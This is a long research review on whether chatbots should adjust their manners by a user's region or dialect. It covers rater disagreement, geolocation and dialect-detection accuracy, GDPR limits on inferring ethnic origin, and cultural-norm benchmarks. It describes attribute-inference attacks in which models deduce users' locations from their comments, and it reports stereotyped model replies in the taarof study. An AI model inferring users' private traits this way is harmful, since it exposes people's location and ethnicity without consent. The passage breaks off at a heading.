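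Some pairs of countries differed more. Labels from Singapore and South Africa differed on 26% of posts, seven points more than labels from random groups, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. British labels, however, matched both Australian and American labels slightly more often than random groups' labels matched each other. These results give a developer little reason to set different general thresholds for hate speech in Britain and the United States.

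Small groups often disagree even when the countries they come from don't differ. Suppose that 70% of people in each of two countries consider a post hateful. A group of five from either country will have a majority for "hateful" about 84% of the time. The two groups will give the post opposite labels about 27% of the time, more often than any pair of countries in CREHate did.

Majority labels also don't show how divided each country is. A vote of three to two produces the same label as a vote of five to nothing. Lee and colleagues measured agreement within each country, on a similar scale from 0 to 1, and found values from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Such values are typical of research on toxic language, but they mean that a substantial number of the Britons who were asked often disagreed with the British label.

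Other datasets have the same problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) re-examines HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset, and reports that raters disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in a smaller test set, every rater chose either "offensive" or "hate speech", so they disagreed only about severity.

Raters who share a dialect also disagree about what is offensive. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three raters for each of three Arabic dialects (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan) judged whether comments in that dialect were sexist. They split on 34.1% of the 6,731 comments, all of which at least two of the three raters had confirmed were in the right dialect. Three people can't represent all speakers of a dialect, so the study doesn't show how much the dialects differ from each other. But a chatbot that correctly recognized the dialect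 would still have no single standard of sexism to follow.

### Predicting one person from a group

If averages are a poor guide to how individuals rate texts, a more detailed description of the person, such as "a Black woman in her forties with a college degree", might help. Researchers have tested this with models that predict how a particular person will rate a particular text.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. White raters may be more likely on average to call AAE toxic, for example, but that doesn't mean every white rater will.

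One study used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans. Its basic model learned each person's habits from that person's earlier ratings. A second version added the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned people to these groups at random. Real group information did not significantly improve results over either alternative. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without gender, 62.3 with it, and 62.4 with random groups.

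This was a demanding test because the basic model already had information on how each person rated other comments. A chatbot has no such information about a new user, so a group average might be better than nothing. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that case in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained a version of the language model Llama 3 on five kinds of rating: offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and safety. The safety ratings came from DICES-350, a dataset in which 104 people judged 350 conversations between humans and AI.

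When the training data included other ratings by the same people, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an ID number for each person improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographics barely helped on any of the five tasks.

Orlikowski and colleagues found out why demographics had seemed useful at first. Nearly all of the gain came from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the description identified them individually. The gain was small for people with common profiles, so the model had probably learned about individuals and hardly anything about groups.

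All the raters in both studies were American, and neither study tested the effect of country or regional dialect. Some of the datasets were also small (262 people rated offensiveness), and a model could miss weak patterns in so few people. Still, the politeness ratings, which are relevant to more than swearing, also showed that a person's past reactions predict their next one much better than a demographic label does. This favours remembering a user's stated preferences over guessing their group. It supports mirroring a user's language less strongly, because these people rated texts, and someone who swears at a chatbot may not want it to swear back.

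In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used prompts instead of training, asking 23 models to judge texts as a person with a given gender, age, race or education would. With no profile, the models' answers were closest to those of white and college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved the answers closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, and the effect was strongest for offensiveness. If the same thing happens with dialect, a chatbot that inferred that a user spoke AAE and then predicted that user's standards could do worse than one that made no guess.

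One of the comments they used shows how much disagreement a group average can hide. Four men and four women rated it. The men all chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while two women found it not offensive at all, one was in the middle, and one found it very offensive. The two averages were identical. When the researchers asked one large model to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its confidence on "not offensive at all". Eight people are too few to establish what men and women think, but the example illustrates how a model answering as a member of a group can miss disagreement within that group.

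People's reactions may depend more on the particular text than on any stable trait. *Who and What?* (2026) re-analyses four datasets on offensive language. In one analysis, the only rater characteristics that mattered consistently were whether raters minded seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. This finding is nearly circular, since people tend to want toxic comments removed, but it suggests that a developer would learn more by asking about the word in question than by asking who the user is.

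### Why one word can still divide two countries

These findings are consistent with the survey evidence that some words, such as "retard", offend people more in one country than in another. The share of variance attributed to country measures how much people in different countries differ in their average ratings across all the comments, so it can be tiny even when country strongly affects the ratings of a few comments.

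Suppose Britons and Americans rate 100 comments for offensiveness, and their average ratings differ on only one, which contains "spaz". Britons give that comment an average of 3 and Americans an average of 1. The two countries' overall averages then differ by only 0.02 points, and country accounts for almost none of the spread in ratings. Yet for that comment, nationality may be the most useful thing to know about the reader. If another comment offended Americans more by the same amount, the overall difference would disappear.

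In the figures from Davani and colleagues, differences of this kind fall under "everything else". *D3CODE* contains some likely examples. North America and Western Europe had similar averages, but most North American raters found a hostile comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most Western European raters did not. The two regions split the same way over a comment about abortion, same-sex marriage and God's law. As few as three people from each region may have rated each comment, so either split could be due to chance.

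CREHate is better suited to finding such differences, because it compares countries post by post and counts every disagreement, whichever country is stricter. The two-point effect of nationality therefore includes differences over particular words. But that effect is an average, and many of the posts don't depend on local knowledge.

Lee and colleagues took 980 of their posts from an existing collection that mostly reflects North America. They gathered the other 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using slurs and group names that local people had suggested. The countries' labels matched for 80.5% of the first set and 76.2% of the second. One Australian post used a slur for Aboriginal people. Most Australian, British and South African raters labelled it hateful, but most American and Singaporean raters didn't, perhaps because few of them recognized the word.

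When Lee and colleagues examined 400 of the disputed posts, they most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by raters' personal views on divisive subjects. Swearing and missing context were also common reasons. Knowing the user's country might help a chatbot interpret an unfamiliar slur, but it would rarely settle whether a joke was sarcastic.

The effect of community membership can also vary by group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A chatbot that treated everyone from a minority as more easily offended would therefore be wrong about several of these groups.

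Researchers find larger differences between countries when they ask about kinds of behaviour instead of particular comments. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, using a main local language in each. They asked how large a fine various kinds of post deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove them, then used the answers to rank 66 kinds of harmful content in each country.

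Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest kinds of content and disagreed more about those in between. The rank of "sexually explicit language", one of the few items mainly about manner, differed by as much as 43 places between countries, and Egyptians ranked it as unusually severe. On the curves the researchers fitted to the answers, a kind of content ranked 43 places higher is roughly two to four times as severe, depending on the country. But the rankings are national averages, with only about 100 people per country judging each kind of content, so they don't show how many Egyptians share that view.

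The strongest evidence for the importance of country comes from a survey of nearly 4,000 people in 14 countries, described in the University of Michigan's *More harm perceived globally regarding online harassment* (2023). Participants judged the harm of four kinds of harassment, including insults on social media, and country was the most important variable, ahead of gender. But country was compared with other measured traits, so individuals within each country could still differ far more than countries do. Participants were also judging harm, which depends on local circumstances as well as taste, so two people could find the same words equally rude and still be right to expect very different consequences. The researchers point out that in some places an insult that damages a woman's reputation can lead to abandonment or violence.

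The ratings support handling regional differences in conduct norms word by word. A developer could apply the same general strictness everywhere and keep a list of words, like "spaz", that mean something different in another country. Building the list would take many more raters per word than these studies had. Even if 70% of Britons and only 30% of Americans objected to a word, groups of five from each country would fail to show the difference about 30% of the time. But once the list existed, the chatbot could mention the British meaning of "spaz" to anyone who used it, without guessing where anyone lived.

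## Accuracy studies: how well a system can tell where a user comes from

A chatbot that treats Britons and Americans differently has to tell them apart first. Systems are very good at identifying the country of an internet connection, much worse at identifying the city, and even worse at recognizing a dialect from a few lines of writing.

### Network addresses

Geolocation providers sell databases that match network addresses to places. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries. They knew the true locations because the observations came from speed tests at schools and from measuring devices whose operators had reported the devices' coordinates.

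All four databases placed connections in the wrong country less than 1% of the time. Many of the mistakes put a connection in a nearby country, such as France instead of Germany. A few were much worse, with two databases placing 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

Location within a country is another matter. On fixed lines, such as home broadband, the median error was between 3 and 16 km, depending on the database. On mobile networks it was between 179 and 207 km. The databases give a single location to a whole block of addresses, and about 70% of the mobile blocks covered places more than 100 km apart. Errors also depended heavily on the continent:

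| Continent | Observations placed more than 100 km from the true location |
|---|---|
| Africa | 66–72% |
| Asia | 53–61% |
| Oceania | 43–46% |
| Americas | 8–22% |
| Europe | 9–20% |

Very few of the measuring devices used mobile networks, so the mobile figures probably come mostly from schools in poorer countries. Those figures may therefore understate how easily a system can locate a phone in Leeds.

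Naming the right city is harder than getting within 100 km of it in Europe. In *IPGeoAI* (2026), a commercial provider named the exact city for 30% of test addresses and the right region for 76%. A newer AI model, which was given the country by the provider, scored 36% and 79%. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports 78.3% accuracy at city level for the best database, but it tested servers that network operators run, which are probably easier to locate than people at home. A developer who wanted one set of manners for Glasgow and another for London should expect accuracy closer to the city figures in *IPGeoAI*.

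The excellent country-level result leaves some people out, because Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that many people seemed to share, including those likely to belong to virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so someone in Leeds who connects through New York appears to be in New York, however good the database is. Even when the database correctly places a traveller, such as an American tourist in Edinburgh, the chatbot will be wrong if it concludes that the tourist has Scottish manners.

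### Dialect in written messages

Wording seems more promising than an address, since people keep their dialect when they travel. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested how well Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, could identify varieties of English in real dialogues. In one of the test's two settings, the model was right 47.4% of the time on average, and extra training on dialect examples raised this to 72.7%. For Australian English, the same training raised accuracy from 12.7% to 46.5%.

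After training, the model labelled 49% of Australian dialogues as British and 59% of Irish dialogues as Scottish. The researchers say these labels may be reasonable, because the varieties share many features and a passage may fit more than one. How much a mix-up matters depends on the norm. Confusing Australians with Britons would do little harm with "spaz", which has drawn complaints in both countries, but could matter a good deal with "bloody".

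The researchers also removed dialogues with obvious clues, such as "Sydney" or "naira" (the Nigerian currency), which made the task harder. They made it easier by removing text without dialect markers and turns with fewer than eight content words, although a chatbot has to answer such messages too.

Some dialects are far easier to recognize in writing than others. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a program that distinguished six varieties of Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, with an average accuracy of 97% on text of the same kind as its training data. Romansh varieties have their own written standards, with different spellings for ordinary words, whereas English speakers in Ohio, Leeds and Sydney spell nearly all words the same way despite pronouncing them very differently.

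### How researchers first detected AAE in tweets

To measure how well a system detects a dialect, researchers need reliably labeled examples, which are hard to get. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected African-American English (AAE) from Twitter on a large scale without asking users how they spoke.

They began with 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their coordinates attached. For each tweet, they looked up the census neighbourhood, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these percentages over all of each user's tweets.

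Next they fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each group. To assign a word in a tweet to a vocabulary, the model multiplies how common the word is in that vocabulary by how much of the tweet the vocabulary seems to account for. In estimating that share, the model gives the user's neighbourhood as much weight as ten words of text.

Suppose a user tweets from neighbourhoods that are 80% Black, and the model has assigned ten other words in a tweet to the white-associated vocabulary. For the next word, the weight on the Black-associated vocabulary is (0 + 10 × 0.8) / (10 + 10), or 0.4. With only two such words, the weight would be 8/12, or about 0.67. The words in a tweet can outweigh the neighbourhood data, but a short tweet has few words, so its label depends largely on where the user tweets from.

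The model picked up a real dialect. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as likely in the Black-associated vocabulary as elsewhere. "Sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as likely. The model used only single words, but the tweets it collected also had AAE grammar. Constructions like "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habitual action, were about 12 times as common in tweets by users with a mostly Black-associated vocabulary as in tweets by users with a mostly white-associated one.

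The labels mean roughly "writes like people who tweet from Black neighbourhoods" and don't record anyone's race or dialect. Blodgett and colleagues called the census figures a rough proxy, and noted that some African Americans don't speak AAE and some AAE speakers aren't African American. Because they didn't know which users spoke AAE, they could show that the collected tweets contain AAE but not what share of AAE speakers the method finds. A detector trained on these labels could match them perfectly and still be wrong about many people.

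An early version of the model sorted words into only two groups, Black and everyone else, and it put Spanish words in the Black-associated vocabulary. Adding more groups fixed this. Other detectors with few categories can make similar mistakes, because they must fit any text that doesn't look like mainstream English into one of those categories.

### Why short and edited messages give so little away

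Most words in an English sentence are the same in every dialect, so a detector depends on the few that differ. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in 50 is a useful clue and that clues occur independently. A ten-word message then has about an 18% chance of containing at least one clue, while a hundred-word message has an 87% chance. The request about Sam is 23 words long, and a user from either Ohio or Leeds could have written any of them.

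People also write differently depending on the reader. Blodgett and colleagues looked for casual writing, and left out retweets, tweets with links and users with 1,000 or more followers. Requests to a chatbot are often more like a note to a colleague. Someone who writes "talmbout" to a friend may well write "talking about" when asking for help with a cover letter.

Software also removes evidence of where a user comes from. A spellchecker set to American English changes "colour" to "color" on a phone in Leeds. An AI system asked to tidy up a message tends to introduce its own vocabulary and punctuation, and it is especially likely to correct unusual spellings such as "sholl". These edits may even lead a detector to infer the wrong place, since it can't tell which words the user chose. More people now write with this kind of help, so a detector that performs well on tweets from 2013 would probably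 do worse on messages from 2026.

### Language models that guess from content

Language models can infer a user's location without relying on dialect, by combining mentions of local shops, the weather and the time with what they know about the world. Staab and colleagues drew attention to this in 2024, using comments from Reddit, a discussion site. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, summarizes their work as showing that models can derive someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that doesn't identify them directly. It also describes how, in April 2025, people posted pictures of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which quickly and often correctly identified where they were.

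Later researchers have reused the test. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which the model plays an expert investigator and reads several comments by one Reddit user. The model has to reason step by step about both the content and the language of the comments, then give its three best guesses about a detail such as where the user lives.

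A chatbot answering a user's first message is in a much weaker position, because it has one message instead of a collection of comments and must act on a single guess. A test can count the guesses London, Dublin and Sydney as a success if any one of them is right, but a chatbot can't follow the norms of all three cities at once. With months of stored conversations, a chatbot would have more to go on than the Reddit test provides. But by then it would also have seen how the user talks and jokes, which is better evidence about their manners than their city is.

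A model can still guess a user's location from content after place names are deleted. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives the example of a model that works out a city from its landmarks, and also notes that researchers lack real-world data for testing such guesses. So a product might infer a location even if its developer never asked for one. A guess from content can also go wrong in a way that a guess from dialect can't, because people often write about places where they don't live. Someone in Ohio who is planning a week in Glasgow might mention more Scottish landmarks than a Glaswegian would.

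### Accents

Speech reveals far more about where someone comes from than writing does, since a speaker's accent affects nearly every word. But an accent recognizer's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which accents it can choose from. Random guessing is right about 17% of the time with six equally common accents and about 6% of the time with 16.

Researchers have drawn up these lists in very different ways. *Vox-Profile* (2025) combined 11 collections of recordings, each with its own labels, into one scheme. It separates English, Scottish, Welsh, Irish and Northern Irish accents but has a single category for Oceania, and it groups some speakers by the family of their first language. The recognizer in *Beyond Controllability* (2026) has six categories, one of which is "British English", so it could label every Glaswegian and Londoner correctly without being able to tell them apart.

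A recognizer can also do well on recordings like those it was trained on and poorly on others. According to *AccentCL* (2026), the widely used program CommonAccent has 16 fixed categories and was trained on a single collection of recordings, which may limit how well it works elsewhere. Neither CommonAccent nor Voxlect, a newer system trained on several collections, can add an accent after training, so a speaker whose accent isn't on the list still gets one of the listed labels.

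African American English (AAE) isn't tied to one region, so a system that sorts accents by country would label its speakers American without indicating that their norms for words like "ass" might differ from those of other Americans.

### People whom these systems misread

Average accuracy doesn't show that some people are much easier to misjudge than others. The signals often contradict each other for people who have moved, such as the woman from Atlanta who now works in Leeds. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) uses a test in which models give a person's place of birth and current location separately, which is more sensible than having them say where somebody is "from". But even two correct answers wouldn't show whether the woman in Leeds had adopted British views of "spaz" or kept the ones she grew up with.

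A system can badly misclassify second-language speakers. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, found that programs for identifying spoken languages often mistook accented speech for the speaker's native language or a related one, apparently because they respond to short patterns of sound. Such a program might therefore classify a Spanish speaker's English as Spanish. In writing, spelling and vocabulary can reflect how someone was taught English rather than where they come from. Someone in Warsaw who learned from British textbooks will write "colour" and "mum" but may never have met a British person or learned what British people consider rude.

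Many people switch between dialects. Blodgett and colleagues allowed for this by letting the mix of vocabularies vary between messages from the same user. A chatbot that saved "speaks AAE" to a user's profile would lose that flexibility and treat a formal letter like banter between friends.

Some people speak a dialect at home but always write standard English, so a text detector will miss them. The users it does find don't represent the whole community, because they write the most distinctively and may also be more relaxed about language than their neighbours.

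People outside a dialect community also borrow its words. Of the 31 AAE spellings that Blodgett and colleagues checked, only "brotha" seems to have passed into general use. But slang spreads through music and social media, so a detector needs constant updating, and one that is slightly out of date will flag teenagers everywhere as AAE speakers. If a chatbot then relaxed its norms on words that belong to Black Americans, it would often do so for people with no connection to that community.

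### When few users speak the dialect

Even a good detector is often wrong when it flags a user as speaking an uncommon dialect. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users speak a certain dialect, and a detector recognizes 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be impressive for short English messages. About half of the users it flags would not speak the dialect.

Out of 10,000 users, 500 speak the dialect, and the detector finds 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 who don't speak it. That makes 925 flagged users, of whom about 49% speak the dialect. If the chatbot changed its manners for everyone flagged, it would be wrong about slightly more than half of them.

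Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 94.75% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common the dialect is. About 82% of flagged users would be speakers if 20% of all users spoke the dialect, but only about 15% would be if 1% did. The share of speakers can vary a lot between products. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), for example, notes that Black Americans were markedly over-represented on Twitter in its early years. A detector that worked acceptably there could produce mostly false alarms in a chatbot with users all over the world.

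Reducing false alarms helps more than finding more speakers. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of non-speakers instead of 5%, about 83% of flagged users would speak the dialect. But a stricter detector would usually miss more speakers, starting with those who write in a nearly standard form.

### From a place to a norm

A developer infers a user's region or dialect to work out which norms the user holds. Going from region or dialect to norms is also uncertain, because people in the same place disagree so much about what is offensive.

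Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A system guesses a user's place correctly 85% of the time. In that place, 65% of people hold a certain norm, such as minding a particular word, compared with 40% of people elsewhere. The chance that this user holds the norm is

0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.6125,

or about 61%. The first part covers users whom the system placed correctly, and the second covers those who actually live elsewhere, some of whom hold the norm anyway. If the chatbot assumed that everyone it placed there minded the word, it would be wrong about nearly four users in ten.

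Better location data would barely help. Even perfect data would give only 65% confidence that a user holds the local norm, because 35% of the people there don't. Location matters more when nearly everyone in a place holds the norm. If 95% did, an 85% accurate guess at location would give 87% confidence and a 99% accurate guess would give 94%. So looking up a user's country from their network address, which is very reliable, is most useful for the few words on which most people in a country agree, provided that the user isn't travelling or using a VPN.

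### Privacy law and inferred origin

A guess about dialect can also reveal legally protected information. If a system infers that a user speaks AAE, it has also inferred that the user is probably Black. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*).

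The prohibition also covers indirect evidence. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the publication of the names of people's partners, from which readers could deduce sexual orientation. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the court applied the prohibition to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including ethnic origin.

A saved label such as "AAE speaker" seems to fit that description. "Probably in Britain" reveals much less, since people of every ethnic origin live there. It's harder to say how the rule applies to a model that reacts to someone's dialect while writing a reply but never records a label. The rule has an exception for explicit consent, but a developer who has to interrupt users to ask for consent could ask them which words they mind instead.

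The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have protected only data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Traits that a company inferred from someone's behaviour would have lost their protection, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the European Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal, and Brandstätter (2025) confirmed in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the final version did not change the definition of sensitive data.

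The package includes a new exemption for AI, but it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that adapts to dialect. The June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) limits the exemption to sensitive data that end up in an AI system incidentally. It excludes sensitive data that people provide to a system in use and cases where a company needs the data for its purpose. A developer who used dialect to choose a chatbot's manners would be using the data deliberately.

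None of these changes is law yet. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February, and its negotiations with the governments can begin only after that. Until they agree on a final text, the current GDPR and the court's broad reading of it apply.

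## Benchmarks: whether models know and apply local norms

Even when a chatbot has correctly inferred that a user is in Egypt, or the user has said so, it can follow Egyptian manners only if its underlying model has learned them. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, so they can score many models in the same way.

### Scoring an Egyptian dinner

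Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built *NormAd*, a typical benchmark of this kind, from rules of etiquette for 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members. They used GPT-4 to turn the rules into 2,633 very short stories that don't mention the country. Each story ends by asking whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. The answer is "yes", "no" or, if the behaviour neither follows nor breaks a rule, "neutral".

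In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the Cultural Atlas, a guest in Egypt should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation, so the correct answer for Egypt is "no". The researchers gave the models this story with three levels of help. The hardest version says only that the dinner takes place in Egypt. An easier one adds the value behind the rule, which is respect for the host's effort, and the easiest states the rule itself. The other two possible answers earn no credit in any version, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of stories it answers correctly.

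Given only the country, the three best models were right 51% to 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding the value raised this to between 59% and 63%. Given the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and people scored 95.6%. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% given the country and the value, but they judged only 12 stories for each country.

These models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher. They were better at recognizing good manners than bad ones, which is a weakness in a chatbot meant to keep users from giving offence. On the neutral stories, the strongest models averaged only 42% even when given the rule.

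### Naming the country

If a model has learned how norms differ between countries, its answers should improve when the question names a country. Lee and colleagues tested this in English with models from late 2023. They asked GPT-4 whether each post in CREHate was hateful and compared its answers with the majority label from each of the five countries. One post sneers at a "pikey", a British slur for Travellers. Most raters in four of the countries called the post hateful, but most Australian raters didn't, so the answer "hate" counts as wrong only for Australia.

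The researchers then repeated the question with a country added, as in "hate or not in Australia". The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, against each country's labels:

| Labels from | No country in the question | That country in the question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| Britain | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Australia | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| South Africa | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Singapore | 74.7 | 73.3 |

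Adding a country to the prompt changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's answers but didn't make it more accurate for any of the five countries. Accuracy had little room to improve for Britain and the United States. Two random groups of CREHate's raters agree on about 81% of posts, so GPT-4 already matched the American labels about as well as another group of people would have.

Singapore is a better test because its labels differed most from those of the other countries. GPT-4 did slightly worse there when given the country's name. Disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't fully explain the low score. On posts where all five raters from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels but only 87% of the Singaporean ones.

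Much newer models still have trouble with differences between countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The respondents had rated 15 kinds of behaviour, such as swearing, flirting and arguing, in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models had to estimate the average rating in a named society, and closer estimates scored better.

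The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. The estimates also poorly reflected which societies were stricter. The researchers correlated the estimates with the real averages for each combination of behaviour and situation. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation. The average was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model.

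Underestimating how much societies differ may be a smaller problem than failing to identify which ones are strict. A forecaster who can barely tell which societies are strict should keep all estimates close to the worldwide average. At GPT-5's average correlation of 0.27, errors are smallest when the estimates vary about 27% as much as the real values, but GPT-5's varied 49% as much. A chatbot that increased its estimates' spread to match the real one, without getting better at identifying strict societies, would make more mistakes.

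Swearing was one of the behaviours the models handled best. GPT-5's correlation was 0.42 for swearing, its highest after kissing and flirting, and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. Still, a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between societies. All four models also overestimated how strict people were, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average.

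About 70% of the survey respondents were students, so the samples were not representative. But GPT-5's estimates hardly improved when the researchers asked it about students specifically.

For a chatbot choosing between British and American manners, the most relevant comparison in this research is between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic.

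Models do much better within one familiar society. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predicted average American judgements better than nearly all the individual participants did. Models also seem to treat the United States as the default. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society's name, three of the four models gave answers closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society. For the fourth, the United States came second. The answers matched real American ratings less closely than they matched the models' estimates, so a developer who sets no local norms may get a model's inaccurate idea of American manners.

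### Problems that nobody asks about

Most users ask for help with something like a party or a letter and mention the awkward detail in passing, without asking whether it is acceptable in their country. Similarly, the user who wants a text for Sam doesn't ask about the word "spaz".

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such details. It has 5,500 cases from ten countries, with one main local language for each country. Of these, 4,500 test resistance to misuse and 1,000 test cultural sensitivity. For the cultural cases, the researchers selected 20 things per country that might cause offence or legal trouble and wrote five ordinary requests around each. Two native speakers per country helped choose the final versions. The researchers ran the test on ten leading models and 27 models made for particular countries. Resistance to misuse did not reliably go together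 with cultural awareness.

Many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, for example. In the Turkish requests about this, the user plans to do so as a small part of some larger task. A model passes if its reply recognizes the problem. GPT-5.2 did the marking, and it agreed with human markers on 87.6% of a sample. These are some of the pass rates, in percent:

| Model | All ten countries | United States | India | Türkiye |
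|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1 | 90 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7 | 87 | 58 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 85 | 63 | 52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 25.4 | 56 | 14 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.5 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of ten leading models | 49.9 | 69.5 | 37.7 | 38.5 |

The models often failed to use knowledge they had. The ten leading models recognized an average of 83.2% of the problems when asked short, direct questions, but 49.9% of the same problems in the longer requests, and every model did worse on the longer requests. A quiz about etiquette would therefore greatly overstate how considerate a chatbot is in use. Models built for a particular country did not do better, and most recognized fewer than 15% of the problems.

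*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found a similar gap with units of measurement, which are easier to score because most countries have official ones. The test conversations contained clues such as the name of a French shop or a French phone number. The user then asked about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed. After one clue, the best models from each developer could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they almost always could. But they often answered in units the user wouldn't normally use.

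Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap, at least for the larger ones. A developer could easily add such an instruction, but it would be riskier for manners than for temperature units, because people in one country agree far more about units than about swearing.

### Polite by the wrong rules

Taarof is a form of ritual politeness in everyday Persian conversation, in which people often refuse things they want and offer things they hope others will decline. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free, and the passenger should insist on paying.

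*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 role-plays in which a model has to reply in its own words. In one of them, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office whose boss gets up to pour coffee and offers the employee a cup. Taarof requires the employee to decline at first, so "Yes, thank you" fails. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour, and its marks matched human marks on 47 of 50 replies. In 30% of the role-plays taarof would be out of place, so a model can't succeed by refusing everything.

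The five models tested responded correctly in only 34% to 42% of the role-plays that called for taarof, but in 76% to 93% of those that didn't. On the role-plays that called for it, native Persian speakers scored 81.8%, and people with no Iranian background scored 42.3%, close to the models' scores. Each group had only 11 people.

A program that measures politeness rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations, so an ordinary measure of politeness would have missed many of the failures. The failures included accepting an offer straight away and thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down.

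Translating the role-plays into Persian improved all five models' performance, GPT-4o's by 33 percentage points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English versions made little difference to the larger models, so language was a much stronger cue for them than the country's name. But language can't distinguish between countries that share one. The effect may be unusually large for taarof, since Eriksson and colleagues found only modest gains from using local languages.

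Training Llama 3 on a few hundred examples of suitable and unsuitable replies helped even more, raising its score where taarof was expected from 37% to 79%. Its score also improved slightly where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. Developers can probably teach a model a norm with little data once somebody has described it in detail, but most local manners are harder to describe than a well-studied ritual like taarof.

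Some replies relied on stereotypes about gender in Iran. When a woman offered to share her lunch with a colleague, GPT-4o declined because sharing food was inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". When a woman offered to pay for dinner, it replied that the man customarily pays. The expected behaviour in these role-plays was the same for men and women, and the researchers point out that a reply can seem correct while relying on a stereotype. Such a reply could get full marks because the scoring checked only for the expected behaviour. An Iranian woman might well prefer a colleague who broke the rules of taarof and accepted the lunch to one who declined it because of her gender.

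### False alarms

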